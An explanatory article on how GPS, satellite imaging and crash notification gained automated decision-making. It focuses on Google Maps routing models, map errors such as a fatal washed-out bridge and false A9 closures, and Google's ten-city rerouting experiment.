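# How GPS navigation, satellite imaging and automatic crash notification gained machine intelligence, and where they begin to decide for people

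## What the three systems did at first, and how automation is described

The Global Positioning System (GPS) is a group of satellites, run by the United States, whose radio signals let a receiver on the ground calculate its position. Europe's Galileo and a few other systems work similarly, and all of them are called global navigation satellite systems (GNSS). An imaging satellite photographs or scans the Earth's surface from orbit. Automatic crash notification (ACN) is equipment in a vehicle, or more recently in a phone, that detects a collision and automatically contacts help.

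The early civil versions of all three systems reported information and left people to interpret it and decide what to do. A GPS receiver gave a position, a satellite sent down a picture and a crashed car placed a phone call. Over about thirty years, companies and public agencies have added software that interprets these reports, recommends a response and, in some uses, carries it out. Most of these additions came as updates to products people already had, so it is hard to say when the systems began to make decisions.

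### How GPS turns travel time into a position

A GPS receiver measures its distance from satellites without transmitting anything. Each satellite broadcasts its own code, a fixed sequence of ones and zeros, and the receiver stores a copy of every code. UNAVCO's *Decoding the GPS Signal* explains that the receiver first identifies the satellite, then shifts its copy of that satellite's code until it lines up with the incoming one. The size of the shift is the signal's travel time, and multiplying it by the speed of light gives the distance. A shift of 70 milliseconds, for example, means a distance of roughly 21,000 km. For a satellite directly overhead, the distance is 20,200 km and the travel time is about 67.3 milliseconds, according to the engineering lecture notes in MSOE's *GPS Operation*.

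One distance places the receiver on a sphere centred on the satellite. A second sphere cuts the first in a circle, and a third cuts that circle at two points, one of which is normally far from the Earth's surface. Three exact distances would therefore be enough to locate the receiver. This method is called trilateration.

The distances are not exact, because light travels 300 metres in a millionth of a second, so a small timing error causes a large error in distance. The satellites carry atomic clocks that are accurate to about 14 billionths of a second, according to MSOE, which corresponds to about 4 metres. The clocks still drift, which UNAVCO says can cause errors of up to 150 km, so a control station on the ground calculates corrections and sends them to users. The station also supplies the satellites' positions to within a few metres, although the satellites travel at about 4 km per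 second.

That leaves the clock in the receiver, which is cheap and much less accurate. The remedy depends on a convenient fact, which Scientific American sets out: the receiver times all the signals at the same instant, so its clock error falsifies every distance by the same amount. The error is then just one more unknown. For each satellite *i*, the measured distance ρ is

ρᵢ = √[(x − xᵢ)² + (y − yᵢ)² + (z − zᵢ)²] + c·b

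where (xᵢ, yᵢ, zᵢ) is the satellite's position, (x, y, z) is the receiver's position, c is the speed of light and b is the error of the receiver's clock. There are four unknowns and each satellite supplies one equation, which is why a receiver needs a fourth satellite. The result is three coordinates and an accurate time. It contains nothing about roads, traffic or where the user wants to go.

For years the US government deliberately made the civil GPS signal less accurate for national security reasons. Under this practice, called Selective Availability, civil users could expect an accuracy of about 100 metres, as the aviation journalist Ramon Lopez reported. Clinton (2000), in *Statement on the Decision To Stop Degrading Global Positioning System Signals*, announced its end on 1 May 2000 and promised positions up to ten times more accurate. He gave the example of an emergency team that could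 now tell which side of a highway to go to. Lopez reported an accuracy of 10 metres after the change, while the government's GPS website, in *Selective Availability*, gives 10 to 20 metres or better.

The change took effect across all the satellites at once, a few minutes after midnight, Eastern time. The White House's *Improving the Civilian Global Positioning System (GPS)* (2000) reports that there were then more than 4 million GPS users, and their existing receivers improved without modification. An error of 100 metres can span several parallel streets, so directions for each turn are far more practical with an error of 10 or 20 metres. By the next morning, though their owners may not have known it, receivers bought to find a rough position were suitable for this new use.

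### Pictures for people to read, and a car that made a phone call

The Corona satellites were the first American reconnaissance satellites to return pictures. Intelligence officials chose the targets beforehand. From August 1960 the satellites dropped capsules of exposed film, which aircraft caught in mid-air, and interpreters then studied the pictures on light tables.

NASA launched the first Landsat, a civil satellite for studying land and natural resources, on 23 July 1972. Its scanner measured the brightness of the ground in four bands of light, two of them in the near infrared, and each picture element covered about 80 metres. The satellite passed over the same ground every 18 days. Instructing a satellite what to record is usually called "tasking", and for Landsat this mostly meant scheduling. The scanner always looked straight down, so controllers decided when to switch it on and sent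 the commands in advance. It recorded whatever was below, including cloud, and the satellite either transmitted the data directly to a ground station or stored it on tape until one came into range.

On the ground, staff turned the data into film and prints for geologists, foresters and crop specialists to examine. Some laboratories were already using computers to sort pixels into types of land cover. The satellite did none of this analysis, and people had to recognise a diseased crop or a geological fault and decide whether anyone should act on it.

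Crash notification came later, when General Motors introduced OnStar in 1996 on Cadillacs of the 1997 model year. The cars already had sensors that set off the airbag when the car slowed violently enough. OnStar connected the airbag system to a built-in cellular phone and a GPS receiver. When an airbag inflated, the phone dialled a call centre and sent the car's identity and position. An adviser there tried to speak to the occupants. If they asked for help or did not answer, the adviser contacted the local emergency services.

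This simple rule had obvious gaps. A crash that did not set off an airbag produced no call, however badly someone was hurt, and the call did not include a measurement of the crash's severity. The reported position was only as accurate as the civil GPS signal, so any unit that relied on that signal alone became more precise in May 2000, along with every other receiver.

### Four functions and ten levels

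Researchers commonly define automation as a machine carrying out a function that a person used to carry out. In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) divided these functions into four types: gathering information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying out the action. Designers can automate each type to a different degree. The researchers intended the model to help designers choose which functions to automate and how far, and they warned that automation changes what people do rather than merely replacing it.

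The idea of degrees of automation is older. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed the remote control of underwater vehicles used for search and object recovery, and considered how much of that control to hand over to a computer. Fully independent robots were not yet feasible, but an operator could already store a series of commands for a mechanical arm, such as unscrewing a nut and dropping it in a box, and start them all with one button. The report included a ten-level scale, which later writers usually quote in the form given in the 2000 paper. That version is paraphrased below.

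| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help: the person decides and acts |
| 2 | Sets out all the options |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few |
| 4 | Suggests one option |
| 5 | Carries out the suggestion if the person approves |
| 6 | Allows the person a limited time to veto, then carries it out |
| 7 | Carries it out, then informs the person |
| 8 | Carries it out and informs the person only if asked |
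| 9 | Carries it out and informs the person only if the program determines that it should |
| 10 | Decides and acts without regard to the person |

The scale mainly covers deciding and acting, not who collected or interpreted the information, so a single number for a whole system can mislead. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (Firlej and Taeihagh, 2020) describes two weapons that show the problem. A precision-guided munition moves and triggers on its own, and in some cases navigates on its own, but does not select its target. The Samsung SGR-1 sentry gun uses motion detectors to find targets on its own, but does not move or trigger on its own. Commanders need to know which functions of each weapon are autonomous, and a single overall level would hide this.

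Sheridan himself remarked in 2000 that people had taken the level descriptions more seriously than he expected. Such levels are still influential, including in the car industry's scale for driving automation, but their usefulness is disputed. Jamieson and Skraaning, drawing on twenty years of realistic simulator studies of complex process control, report that such models have been of little use in predicting how well people and machines perform together. This is a good reason not to treat a level as a safety rating, but a weaker objection to using the functions and levels to describe who does what.

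### What happens if nobody responds

The most important difference on the scale is between levels 5 and 6. At level 5 there is a **human in the loop**, and the system acts only if a person approves. At level 6 there is a **human on the loop**, and the system acts unless a person stops it in time. The screen might look the same in both cases, with the same recommendation and the same two buttons. But the **default action**, which is what the system does if the person does nothing, is different, so a level 6 system goes ahead even if the operator is distracted or asleep.

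A person in the loop does not necessarily exercise judgement. Firlej and Taeihagh quote a US delegation to an international group of experts on autonomous weapons as arguing that an operator who reflexively presses a button to approve recommended strikes exercises little or no judgement. The operator's formal role and actual behaviour therefore need to be examined separately.

To see how these terms apply together, suppose a driver makes the same trip with a paper map, then with a satnav that shows a route, and then in a car that follows the route by itself while the driver supervises.

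| Function | Paper map | Satnav that shows a route | Car that follows the route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | The driver reads signs and looks for landmarks | A GPS receiver measures the position; the driver watches the road | The receiver, cameras and other sensors measure position and surroundings |
| Analysing it | The driver finds the car's place on the map and compares roads | Software places the car on a road and estimates journey times | Software does this and also interprets the traffic around the car |
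| Selecting a decision | The driver chooses the route | Software suggests a route; the driver accepts or ignores it | Software chooses each turn; the driver can overrule it |
| Carrying out the action | The driver steers | The driver steers | The car steers; the driver can take over |

The satnav would probably sit at level 4 on the ten-level scale, since it suggests one option and does nothing more. That modest level reflects the driver's freedom to refuse the suggestion, but it doesn't show that software has taken over most of the analysis. A driver in an unfamiliar town has no easy way to check that analysis. If the stored map contains a mistake, the driver receives a wrong instruction with no sign that it might be wrong.

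A satnav and a self-steering car may show exactly the same route, but they differ in what happens when the driver does nothing. With a satnav, the car goes straight on at a junction unless the driver turns the wheel, so each turn is in effect the driver's approval of the route. A self-steering car makes the turn unless the driver intervenes.

### Automatic, automated, autonomous, intelligent

People use the words for automation loosely, and specialists disagree about them too. In the literature that Firlej and Taeihagh survey, "automatic" usually refers to simple, mechanical responses, "automated" to more complex systems that follow rules, and "autonomous" to machines with some ability to learn. They find little agreement on what "autonomy" means, and note that many real machines fall along a spectrum. Rakow (2023), in *Framing Relevance for Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems*, instead defines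 an autonomous system as one that decides rationally based on its own beliefs. These beliefs are an internal model of the world, which may be wrong, and the system chooses the actions that this model predicts will succeed.

By either of these standards, the OnStar unit of 1996 was not autonomous, because it learned nothing and had no model of the world. But it placed a call that nobody had approved. That fact is more useful than the unit's machinery for working out who controls an outcome, so **autonomy** here means the extent to which a system selects and carries out actions without a person approving each one. This can differ from one function to the next.

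"Intelligent" is no easier to define. *What is an intelligent system?* (Molina, 2026) considers three common tests and finds none satisfactory. Calling a system intelligent because it uses artificial intelligence methods is circular. Judging it by how well it achieves goals does not give a general test, because success depends on the task. Comparing it with human abilities fails because there is no agreement on which abilities count. Molina instead describes intelligent systems as able to perceive their environment, assess the situation, decide on actions and execute them. This description is close to the four functions, and it also covers systems that only recommend an action to the user.

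Much of the newer software in navigation, imaging and crash response depends on **machine learning**. Programmers supply many past examples with known answers, such as journeys and how long each took, instead of writing out a rule. The program adjusts its internal numbers until its answers come close to the known ones. It then applies those numbers to new cases, and may do badly on cases that differ from the examples.

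A system can therefore have either intelligence or autonomy without much of the other. The early crash call was autonomous but not intelligent, since it acted directly on one fixed rule. A route planner that has learned from millions of earlier journeys but leaves the steering to the driver is intelligent with very little autonomy, at least while the driver is really the one choosing the route.

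## Route guidance in Google Maps

Google Maps is a route planner of this kind. Google built it over the years from parts that each did a fairly modest job, beginning with the calculation that places the user's location on the right road. Much of what outsiders know about those parts comes from papers by Google researchers, each of which describes the system as it was in a particular year.

### From a dot on the map to a suggested route

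A GPS position can be off by 10 or 20 metres, and a motorway and the service road beside it can be closer together than that, so the position alone does not show which road a car is on. Software identifies the road through map matching, which compares recent positions with the stored road map and takes into account the car's direction and which roads it could have reached from the last one. Machines took over this part of the information analysis early.

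To suggest a route, the software treats the road map as a graph, a set of points (junctions) joined by links (roads). Each link has a weight, usually the road's travel time. The classic way to find the route with the lowest total weight is an algorithm that the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra published in 1959.

Suppose a driver wants to go from junction A to junction E, and the other junctions are B, C and D. The roads are all one-way and take the following times in minutes: A to B 4, A to C 6, B to C 1, B to D 7, C to D 4, C to E 10 and D to E 3. The program records the shortest time it has found so far from A to each junction. It then fixes the lowest time not yet fixed, checks whether going through that junction gives a quicker way to the next ones, and repeats. No road takes less than zero minutes, so a later detour can't improve on a fixed time.

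| Junction fixed | Best time to B | Best time to C | Best time to D | Best time to E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, at 0 minutes | 4 | 6 | not reached | not reached |
| B, at 4 minutes | fixed | 5, through B | 11, through B | not reached |
| C, at 5 minutes | fixed | fixed | 9, through C | 15, through C |
| D, at 9 minutes | fixed | fixed | fixed | 12, through D |

The recommended route is A–B–C–D–E, which takes 12 minutes. If the predicted time from C to D rises from 4 minutes to 8, reaching D from A takes 13 minutes through C but 11 minutes if the driver goes directly from B to D. The recommendation therefore becomes A–B–D–E, which takes 14 minutes, compared with 16 for the old route. The recommendation changes once the predicted time from C to D exceeds 6 minutes, so an error of just over two minutes on one road can send the driver a different way. If the higher prediction was wrong and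 the road still takes 4 minutes, the driver loses two minutes and has no way to find out.

Real maps are much larger. *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (Barnes and colleagues, 2023) used a graph with 200 million road segments. At that size, computers do much of the work in advance, for example by storing shortcuts across long stretches of road. When machines took over calculating routes, they also began to take over choosing them. The driver received one suggestion or a short list, and a driver who didn't compare the options got the first one.

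### Live traffic and predicted traffic

The calculation depends on accurate travel times. A simple planner can estimate them by dividing each road's length by its speed limit. Google replaced these fixed times with ones based on speeds measured from the phones of people on the road. It thus took over gathering traffic information from drivers, who had relied on the radio and the queue in front of them.

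Live speeds go out of date during the trip, however. A driver who sets off at half past four may not reach the ring road until rush hour. Derrow-Pinion, She and colleagues (2021), in *ETA Prediction with Graph Neural Networks in Google Maps*, measured the effect on typical stretches of road in New York. Estimates based on current speeds had a root mean square error (which gives extra weight to large misses) of 42 seconds for a car entering the stretch at once and 70 seconds for one entering an hour later. Estimates based on averages for the same hour and day of the week over the previous 17 weeks had errors of 48 and 52 seconds, respectively.

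The researchers' own model, which Google put into service, combined both kinds of data in a graph neural network, a machine learning program that passes information along the links between points in a graph. Each point is a short road segment, usually 50 to 100 metres long, and about 20 segments form a stretch that drivers commonly follow. A list of numbers describes each segment's features, including its length, road type, and recent and past speeds. The network repeatedly updates these numbers using those of neighbouring segments, so a queue on one segment can affect the estimate for the segment behind it. It then combines the numbers to estimate the travel time for the whole stretch. It was trained on the times that drivers took, including 661 million examples from Los Angeles.

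The researchers trained separate versions of the model for 0, 10, 20, 30 and 60 minutes ahead, and the software uses them in sequence. If the first stretch of a trip takes 12 minutes, the software needs the travel time for the second stretch 12 minutes from now. Suppose the model predicts that the second stretch will take 8 minutes for a car entering it 10 minutes from now and 10 minutes for a car entering it 20 minutes from now. A straight line between the two predictions gives 8.4 minutes, so the car should reach the third stretch 20.4 minutes after setting off.

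Google counted an arrival estimate as bad when its error passed a threshold that the researchers did not specify. In Sydney, the new model produced over 40% fewer bad estimates than the previous system, which applied a simple linear formula to each segment separately. Modeling the connections between segments as a graph probably accounts for only part of this improvement. Over a week of real trips in New York in January 2021, the new model had a typical error of 118.6 seconds, compared with 119.8 for a simpler neural network that ignored those connections and 130.1 for estimates based on live speeds alone.

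The model covered about a million stretches of road, mostly motorways, main roads and popular shortcuts. Google used simpler models for less busy roads, which matters when a diversion sends people down a lane that few normally use.

When Google Maps began to predict traffic, it took over another part of the analysis, one that drivers cannot easily redo themselves. They can see a queue ahead, but not the traffic that will be on a bridge in 40 minutes.

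### Learning what drivers prefer

People sometimes prefer a slower route because they may dislike U-turns, unpaved tracks or a narrow lane that saves one minute. Google had manually tuned penalties for such things. Barnes and colleagues instead tried to learn the penalties from the routes people drove, using **inverse reinforcement learning**. This method infers what reward would explain observed behaviour, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning looks for behaviour that earns a given reward.

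Each road segment gets a reward of zero or less, and a route's total reward R is the sum over its segments. In the classic version of the method, the probability that a driver takes a particular route is

P(route) = e^R(route) / Σ e^R(any possible route)

Suppose there are only two routes, with totals of −12 and −14. The formula predicts that 88% of drivers will take the first. If only half of them do, training adjusts the roads' rewards until the two totals are equal. The new rewards reflect that people like the second route more than its travel time would suggest.

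Considering every possible route is slow on a worldwide map, so Barnes and colleagues considered all the alternatives only for the first ten steps away from a driver's route and assumed the single best path after that. Training was 70% faster than with the classic method, and the routes were slightly better. The team trained the final model on 110 million trips from Google Maps users. It has 360 million adjustable numbers, most of them corrections to individual road segments.

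The researchers counted a suggestion as correct only if it matched the driver's whole route exactly. For driving worldwide, the share of exact matches rose from 42.8% with the manual penalties to 49.6%, a relative gain of 15.9%. For mopeds and other two-wheelers, the gain was 24.1% in nine test cities.

The researchers acknowledged that poor example trips would teach the model some preferences that people do not have. The trips also came from people who had navigation switched on, many of whom were presumably following Google's earlier suggestions, so the model may partly learn what Google used to recommend. Drivers who disliked a narrow lane used to refuse it themselves, but the software now applies an average of other people's dislikes before it suggests a route.

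### Fuel-saving routes and the Salt Lake City simulation

In October 2021 Google added fuel consumption to the criteria Maps used to choose routes in the United States. When two routes had about the same arrival time, Maps preselected the one estimated to use less fuel. Drivers could turn this off, but unless they did, Google's balance of time against fuel applied to every trip.

Arora, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying the sustainability impact of Google Maps*, estimated how the older guidance, based on travel time alone, affected emissions. They simulated traffic in Salt Lake City on a December day in 2020, with 45,000 road segments and between 82,500 and 137,000 trips an hour. In the first run, the cars followed routes taken from people's location history. In the second, a random group of cars took the fastest route at the time of departure. The size of this group matched the number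 of requests for Google Maps navigation in those hours. On average, the group's travel time fell by 6.5% and its carbon dioxide emissions by 1.7%. Among the cars whose route changed, the reductions were 12.5% and 3.4%.

Traffic was lighter than usual because of the pandemic, and the researchers left out trips of more than 20 minutes. Simulated journey times differed from recorded ones by about 17% outside the rush hour and 25% in it, although some of this error should cancel out when comparing two simulations. Simulated cars could not change route once under way. Some drivers in the first run were probably using navigation already, which would make the estimated savings too low. More importantly, the percentages cover only the guided cars, not the other traffic on the roads where the guidance sent those cars. All the authors worked for Google.

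They expected larger savings in heavier traffic. *The traffic concentration effects of urban navigation services* (2024) casts doubt on this. Its simulations used recommendations from Google Maps, Bing Maps, Mapbox and TomTom in three cities of different sizes. In light traffic, navigation reduced emissions. In heavy traffic, it reduced them when few drivers used it, but the benefit weakened, vanished or reversed as more drivers did. Routes that are best for each driver separately can be bad for all of them together. Google later addressed this problem in an experiment with deliberate rerouting in ten cities.

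### Conversation with Gemini

Google added its AI assistant, Gemini, to navigation in November 2025. Gemini is based on large language models, programs that learn from large amounts of text and can hold a conversation. The announcement, *Google Maps navigation gets a powerful boost with Gemini* (Moore, 2025), gives the example of a driver who asks aloud for a cheap restaurant with vegan food along the route, asks about parking and then says "OK, let's go there." Drivers can also report an accident or add an appointment to a calendar by speaking. Spoken directions began to mention landmarks, which Gemini picks by comparing data on 250 million places with street-level photographs. Android users in the United States also began to receive warnings of closures and jams when they had not asked for directions.

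*How we're reimagining Maps with Gemini* (Daniel, 2026) announced two further changes in March 2026. Ask Maps answers questions about places and tailors the answers to the user's past searches and saved places. If these show that someone likes vegan restaurants, it suggests them without being asked. It launched first in the United States and India. Immersive Navigation shows the route in three dimensions, with lanes, crossings and traffic lights, and began in the United States.

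With these changes, Google Maps can select the destination as well as the route. Someone who used to choose a restaurant and then ask for directions can now get both from a single question. Gemini can also carry out a small part of the plan by making the calendar entry itself, but only when the user requests it, and the driver still steers.

Moore's and Daniel's examples concern conversation, landmarks, pictures of the road and traffic reports, and neither described Gemini as calculating the route. Daniel mentioned more than 5 million traffic updates a second. The arrival-time model and the learned preferences may well still be in use in some form, but neither Moore nor Daniel explained how Maps now weighs time, fuel and preference.

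### Wrong maps and wrong predictions

A bad route can come from an error in the map or from a wrong travel-time prediction for a road that is mapped correctly. In the five-junction example, a map error would add or remove the road from C to D, while a prediction error would give that road the wrong travel time. Better traffic prediction doesn't correct map errors, such as a bridge that is still on the map but no longer exists.

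Philip Paxson was following Google Maps' directions home in Hickory, North Carolina, when his truck went off the edge of a washed-out bridge and he drowned, according to a lawsuit his family filed against Google in September 2023. The accident happened on a dark, rainy night in September 2022. The family claims that the bridge had collapsed nine years earlier (SAN, *Family sues Google over man’s death after he followed Maps’ directions*). State troopers found no barriers or warning signs, Fortune (2023) reported, and the state patrol said that neither local nor state officials maintained the bridge. The family also sued companies that it held responsible for the bridge and the land.

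The court filing included emails from a resident who had used the "suggest an edit" feature in September 2020 to warn Google about the bridge. The journalist Hannah Schoenbaum wrote that Google confirmed in November 2020 that it had received her report and was reviewing it, but the family alleged that it took no further action. If that is right, Google had the correct information for almost two years without updating the map. Google expressed sympathy and said that it was reviewing the lawsuit.

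In September 2026 the map contained the opposite mistake. Clubic's *À cause d'un bug, Google Maps envoie de nombreux automobilistes*, which draws on the BBC's reporting, reports that Google Maps showed part of the A9, a main road through Scotland, as closed when it was open. From Friday to Monday, Maps sent drivers onto a single-track road between Ballinluig and Guay with no proper passing places. Motorhomes, a large coach and a car towing a boat met oncoming traffic and had to reverse. One resident took almost 45 minutes to make the ten-minute drive to her parents, and villagers feared that an ambulance or fire engine could not get through.

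Scotland's transport agency announced on social media that the A9 was open and warned drivers about the unsuitable diversion. Google removed the false closures and blamed "a technical problem", but did not say where they had come from. A local campaigner said Google removed them only after a member of her group contacted the Google Maps team in London. In *Google Maps Glitch Wreaks Havoc In Scotland*, deCourville (2026) also blamed the disruption on a software fault.

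The Courier reported that during earlier roadworks near Perth, Maps had also shown another part of the A9 as closed and sent traffic through villages such as Almondbank. In May 2025, false closures on Google Maps sent thousands of German drivers off motorways. According to Clubic, Google said that it took traffic information from public authorities, other companies and users, but never said which source had been wrong, so it is unclear whether a person or a program introduced the error.

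The false closure only partly explains the trouble in the Scottish villages. Even with the A9 excluded, the software must have rated a single-track road as a reasonable replacement, apparently for a coach as well as a small car. Each driver's route may have looked quick until other drivers received the same advice.

Even a road closure can be difficult to show on a map. After a winter storm, New Zealand's State Highway 6 remained legally closed, but drivers could use it in three escorted convoys a day, weather permitting. The Otago Daily Times article *Continuing SH6 closure ‘costly’ for West Coast tourism* reports that Google Maps sent all travellers on a nine-hour detour and that tourism businesses complained of lost bookings. The map was legally correct but gave travellers the false impression that they could not get through.

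The Mojave Desert case is harder to classify. In November 2023 a dust storm disrupted the motorway from Las Vegas towards Los Angeles, and Google Maps suggested a quicker route to drivers. It led them onto rough desert tracks where ordinary cars struggled and some were damaged. Google apologised and stopped recommending the route. Unlike the bridge in Hickory, the tracks existed. The map may have described their surface wrongly, or the software may have predicted a normal speed for roads that few cars had used.

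Preferences learned from drivers' trips can sometimes compensate for errors in the map. In Nottingham, Google's map marked a useful road as private because it had a gate, although the gate was never closed, and the software sent drivers on a long, narrow detour. Barnes and colleagues' model learned to favour the gated road, which compensated for the error. This requires enough trips to learn from, and quiet residential roads and desert tracks have few.

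### What a driver can see of the reasons

A driver can refuse any suggested turn, and in that sense always decides. But to refuse for a good reason, the driver needs better information than the software has or some idea of why it selected the route. On the night Paxson died, apparently nothing at the roadside showed that the map was wrong. Drivers on the A9 could see that the road was open where they were, but not whether it was open a few kilometres ahead. People who have found navigation reliable for years also have little practice in doubting it.

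*Why is My Route Different Today?* (Schild, Gollapudi and colleagues, 2025) describes a driver whose navigation software suggests an odd route through a small town because of a street fair 20 blocks away. The fair is outside the visible part of the map, so the driver ignores the advice and ends up on a complicated drive around the fair. Listing every delay in the area would not help much, since most of them have nothing to do with the choice of route.

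Their solution is to look for the smallest amount of traffic that is enough to explain the route. Each road *e* has a travel time without traffic, ℓ(e), and a current travel time, u(e). The algorithm looks for times w(e) that

minimise Σ τ(e)·(w(e) − ℓ(e)), with ℓ(e) ≤ w(e) ≤ u(e),

while the suggested route remains a fastest one. The factor τ(e) sets how heavily each road's delay counts. Allowing part of a delay to count is a deliberate simplification, because finding the smallest possible set of delayed roads would take far too long on a large map.

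In the five-junction example, suppose the road from A to C is also slow today and takes 9 minutes instead of 6. The explanation omits this delay because A–B–D–E does not depend on it. Raising the time from C to D from 4 minutes to 6 is enough to make the suggested route as fast as any other, so traffic between C and D could be the only reason given to the driver. In a real case from Seattle, the method identified heavy traffic on the Route 520 bridge as the reason to take I-90, a longer road.

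This kind of explanation covers only traffic, and leaves out fuel and the millions of learned corrections to individual roads. It also depends on the reported travel times being correct. In the case of the false closure in Scotland, the method would have given drivers a short, clear but false reason, that the A9 was closed.

Since March 2026, Daniel wrote, Google Maps has shown drivers some of the trade-offs between routes, such as a longer trip with less traffic or a faster one with a toll, and it also warns of crashes and roadworks that other drivers have reported. This helps people choose a route when the information is correct. To question a closure, a driver would need to know who reported it and when, and perhaps whether cars are still moving along the road.

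Večernji list's *Tisuće vozača skrenulo s autoceste zbog jedne pogreške* reports that when Google Maps falsely showed part of Germany's A3 motorway as closed during a morning rush hour, several drivers telephoned the police to ask whether it had reopened.

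## Google's rerouting experiment in ten cities

Google blamed the Scottish detours on a technical problem, but its researchers have also diverted drivers on purpose. For six months they changed how Google Maps chose routes in ten US cities, including Los Angeles, San Francisco, Chicago and Atlanta, to draw traffic away from about 100 congested stretches of road in each. Their paper, *Urban congestion relief experiments through routing-app interventions*, appeared in *Nature Cities* in June 2026. In Google's own account, *The power of collaboration*, Arora and Kreidieh (2026) describe the work as the first large real-world study of using navigation apps to improve traffic.

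### Why the best route for each driver can be bad for all

Suppose a thousand drivers travel from a suburb into a city each morning. The highway takes 10 + n/50 minutes, where n is the number of drivers using it, and a back road always takes 30 minutes. With 999 drivers, the highway still takes slightly less than 30 minutes, so the last driver chooses it too. The highway then takes 30 minutes, the same as the back road. Traffic researchers call this a user equilibrium, because no driver can save time by switching alone.

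| Drivers on the highway | Highway time | Back road time | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 30 minutes | 30 minutes | 30 minutes |
| 980 | 29.6 minutes | 30 minutes | 29.6 minutes |
| 500 | 20 minutes | 30 minutes | 25 minutes |
| 250 | 15 minutes | 30 minutes | 26.25 minutes |

The average time is 30 − n/50 + n²/50,000 minutes, which is lowest when n is 500. This even split is the system optimum. Drivers don't reach it by themselves because each considers only their own travel time. An extra driver on the highway lengthens every other highway trip by 1/50 of a minute, or 1.2 seconds. With a thousand drivers on the highway, that delays the others by a total of about 20 minutes.

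One remedy is marginal-cost routing, used in the Center for Transportation Studies' *Real-time marginal cost estimation for eco-routing navigation guidance*. For each route, the software adds the driver's own travel time to the delay the driver would cause others, then compares the totals. With 500 drivers on the highway, its total is 20 + 10 = 30 minutes, the same as for the back road, so there is no reason to move anyone else. The delay to others is difficult to estimate in real traffic.

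Nobody in the example takes longer than the original 30 minutes. But half the drivers are on a road that takes ten minutes longer than the highway, and any of them could save almost ten minutes by switching back. If enough of them did, the benefit would disappear. So the even split lasts only if something keeps drivers on the back road, such as a toll on the highway, public spirit or an app that lists the slower road first.

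A small diversion can still be worthwhile. Moving 20 drivers saves the other 980 about 24 seconds each, and the gain from moving each additional driver shrinks to zero at the even split.

Researchers have disagreed about how much real cities could gain from central routing. Çolak, Lima and González (2016), in *Understanding congested travel in urban areas*, combined the road networks of five cities with morning travel patterns from mobile phone data. They simulated central routing that gave varying weight to the common good, and found that a moderate weight was enough to save significant travel time overall. *The impact of digital navigation on travel behaviour* describes a less encouraging modelling study of the 2016 Olympics in Rio de Janeiro. Drivers who kept to their usual routes would have taken up to 7% longer than with either individual or system-wide routing, but it was unclear whether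 system-wide routing was much better than individual routing.

### Leonia and the simulated cities

In 2017, navigation apps repeatedly directed drivers from congested highways through the narrow streets of Leonia, a small town in New Jersey. So many cars came that residents could not get out of their driveways. The streets jammed because many drivers at once received advice that looked good for a single trip, not because anyone had chosen to send traffic through Leonia.

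System-wide routing might not have spared the town. A program that minimises the total travel time of all drivers also leaves out the effects on residents, unless its designers make it weigh noise, danger and blocked driveways against travel time or bar it from using small streets.

Cities have had limited ways to respond. Los Angeles made Baxter Street one-way after the steep, narrow road became a commuter shortcut, according to *Google Maps Sent Drivers the Long Way on Purpose, Without Their Consent* (2026), an article on the conservative American news site RedState. Fremont, California, reported a new road sign to the navigation app Waze through a data-sharing programme, and Waze soon stopped sending drivers that way. Google owns Waze, but Google Maps took more than three months to recognise the same sign, KALW reported.

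*The traffic concentration effects of urban navigation services* found in simulations that apps can stop reducing emissions in heavy traffic once enough drivers use them. The researchers raised the share of drivers who followed an app from 0 to 100% in steps of ten percentage points, and repeated each step ten times with a different random selection of drivers. The other drivers took the fastest route with small random deviations, to represent imperfect knowledge of the roads.

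During rush hour in Milan, Rome and Florence, the turning point came when about 60% of drivers followed the app, according to Contropiano's *Google Maps peggiora il traffico?* (2026). When everyone followed it, the variety of roads in use fell by as much as 14%. Traffic moved from central streets to main roads further out. Florence's ring road had room for the extra traffic, but Rome's was already full.

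The 60% mark does not hold in every study. NextDraft's *Get Your App Out of My Way* quotes an article about research in which total time in traffic rose when only 20% of drivers used apps. The Italian simulations also did not establish how much the effect grows when diverted traffic changes the app's next recommendations. In Leonia and in these simulations, the harm came from advice that served each driver separately. Google's experiment tested whether advice that took other traffic into account could do better on real roads.

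### A penalty on crowded roads

The researchers chose the segments from records of recurring bottlenecks and heavy rush-hour traffic. On some days, the routing software treated a trip through one of them as costlier than it was. In effect, the software minimised

Σ [t(e) + p(e)]

where t(e) is the predicted travel time on road e and p(e) is a penalty, which is zero except on the chosen segments. In full marginal-cost routing, p(e) would be the delay that one more car causes for others. Arora and Kreidieh do not say how large Google's penalties were.

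In the five-junction example from earlier, the fastest route took 12 minutes and used the road from C to D. The next best took 14 minutes and avoided that road. Adding a 2.5-minute penalty to the road makes the first route count as 14.5 minutes, so the software recommends the second and the driver loses two minutes. A wrong travel-time prediction for that road could have the same result, but here the prediction is correct and the penalty changes the recommendation.

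A single 2.5-minute penalty on a trip can divert a driver only to a route whose predicted travel time is at most 2.5 minutes longer. Google also restricted the diversions to alternatives with similar travel times and similar types of road, which should have kept most highway traffic out of places like Leonia. Under 2% of the trips Google observed received a different recommendation. In San Francisco, for example, some drivers took Interstate 280 instead of Highway 101, according to unwire.hk's *Google Maps 刻意令 2% 司機繞路 實測證實少量分流可緩解擁堵* (2026).

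### Why whole cities alternated

Many experiments randomly assign people to a treatment group or a control group and compare the two. On a road network this can give the wrong answer, because the two groups share the roads. Suppose researchers picked 500 of the thousand drivers at random and sent them along the back road. Those drivers would take 30 minutes and the control group 20, so the diversion would appear to add ten minutes per trip. In fact it would have cut the average from 30 minutes to 25, because it also made the control group's trips faster.

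Google instead used a **switchback** design, in which an entire city switched between the altered and the normal software each day. On altered days, the penalties applied to every trip that would have used one of the chosen segments. The researchers could then compare all traffic on altered days with all traffic on normal days. Because a week has an odd number of days, strict alternation also gives each weekday the altered software one week and the normal software the next.

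Weather, crashes and public events still make one day differ from another. To separate their influence from that of the rerouting, the researchers used a hierarchical Bayesian model, which estimated effects for whole cities and individual hours together. The model assumes that these effects are related, so an estimate based on little data moves towards those of similar cities or hours.

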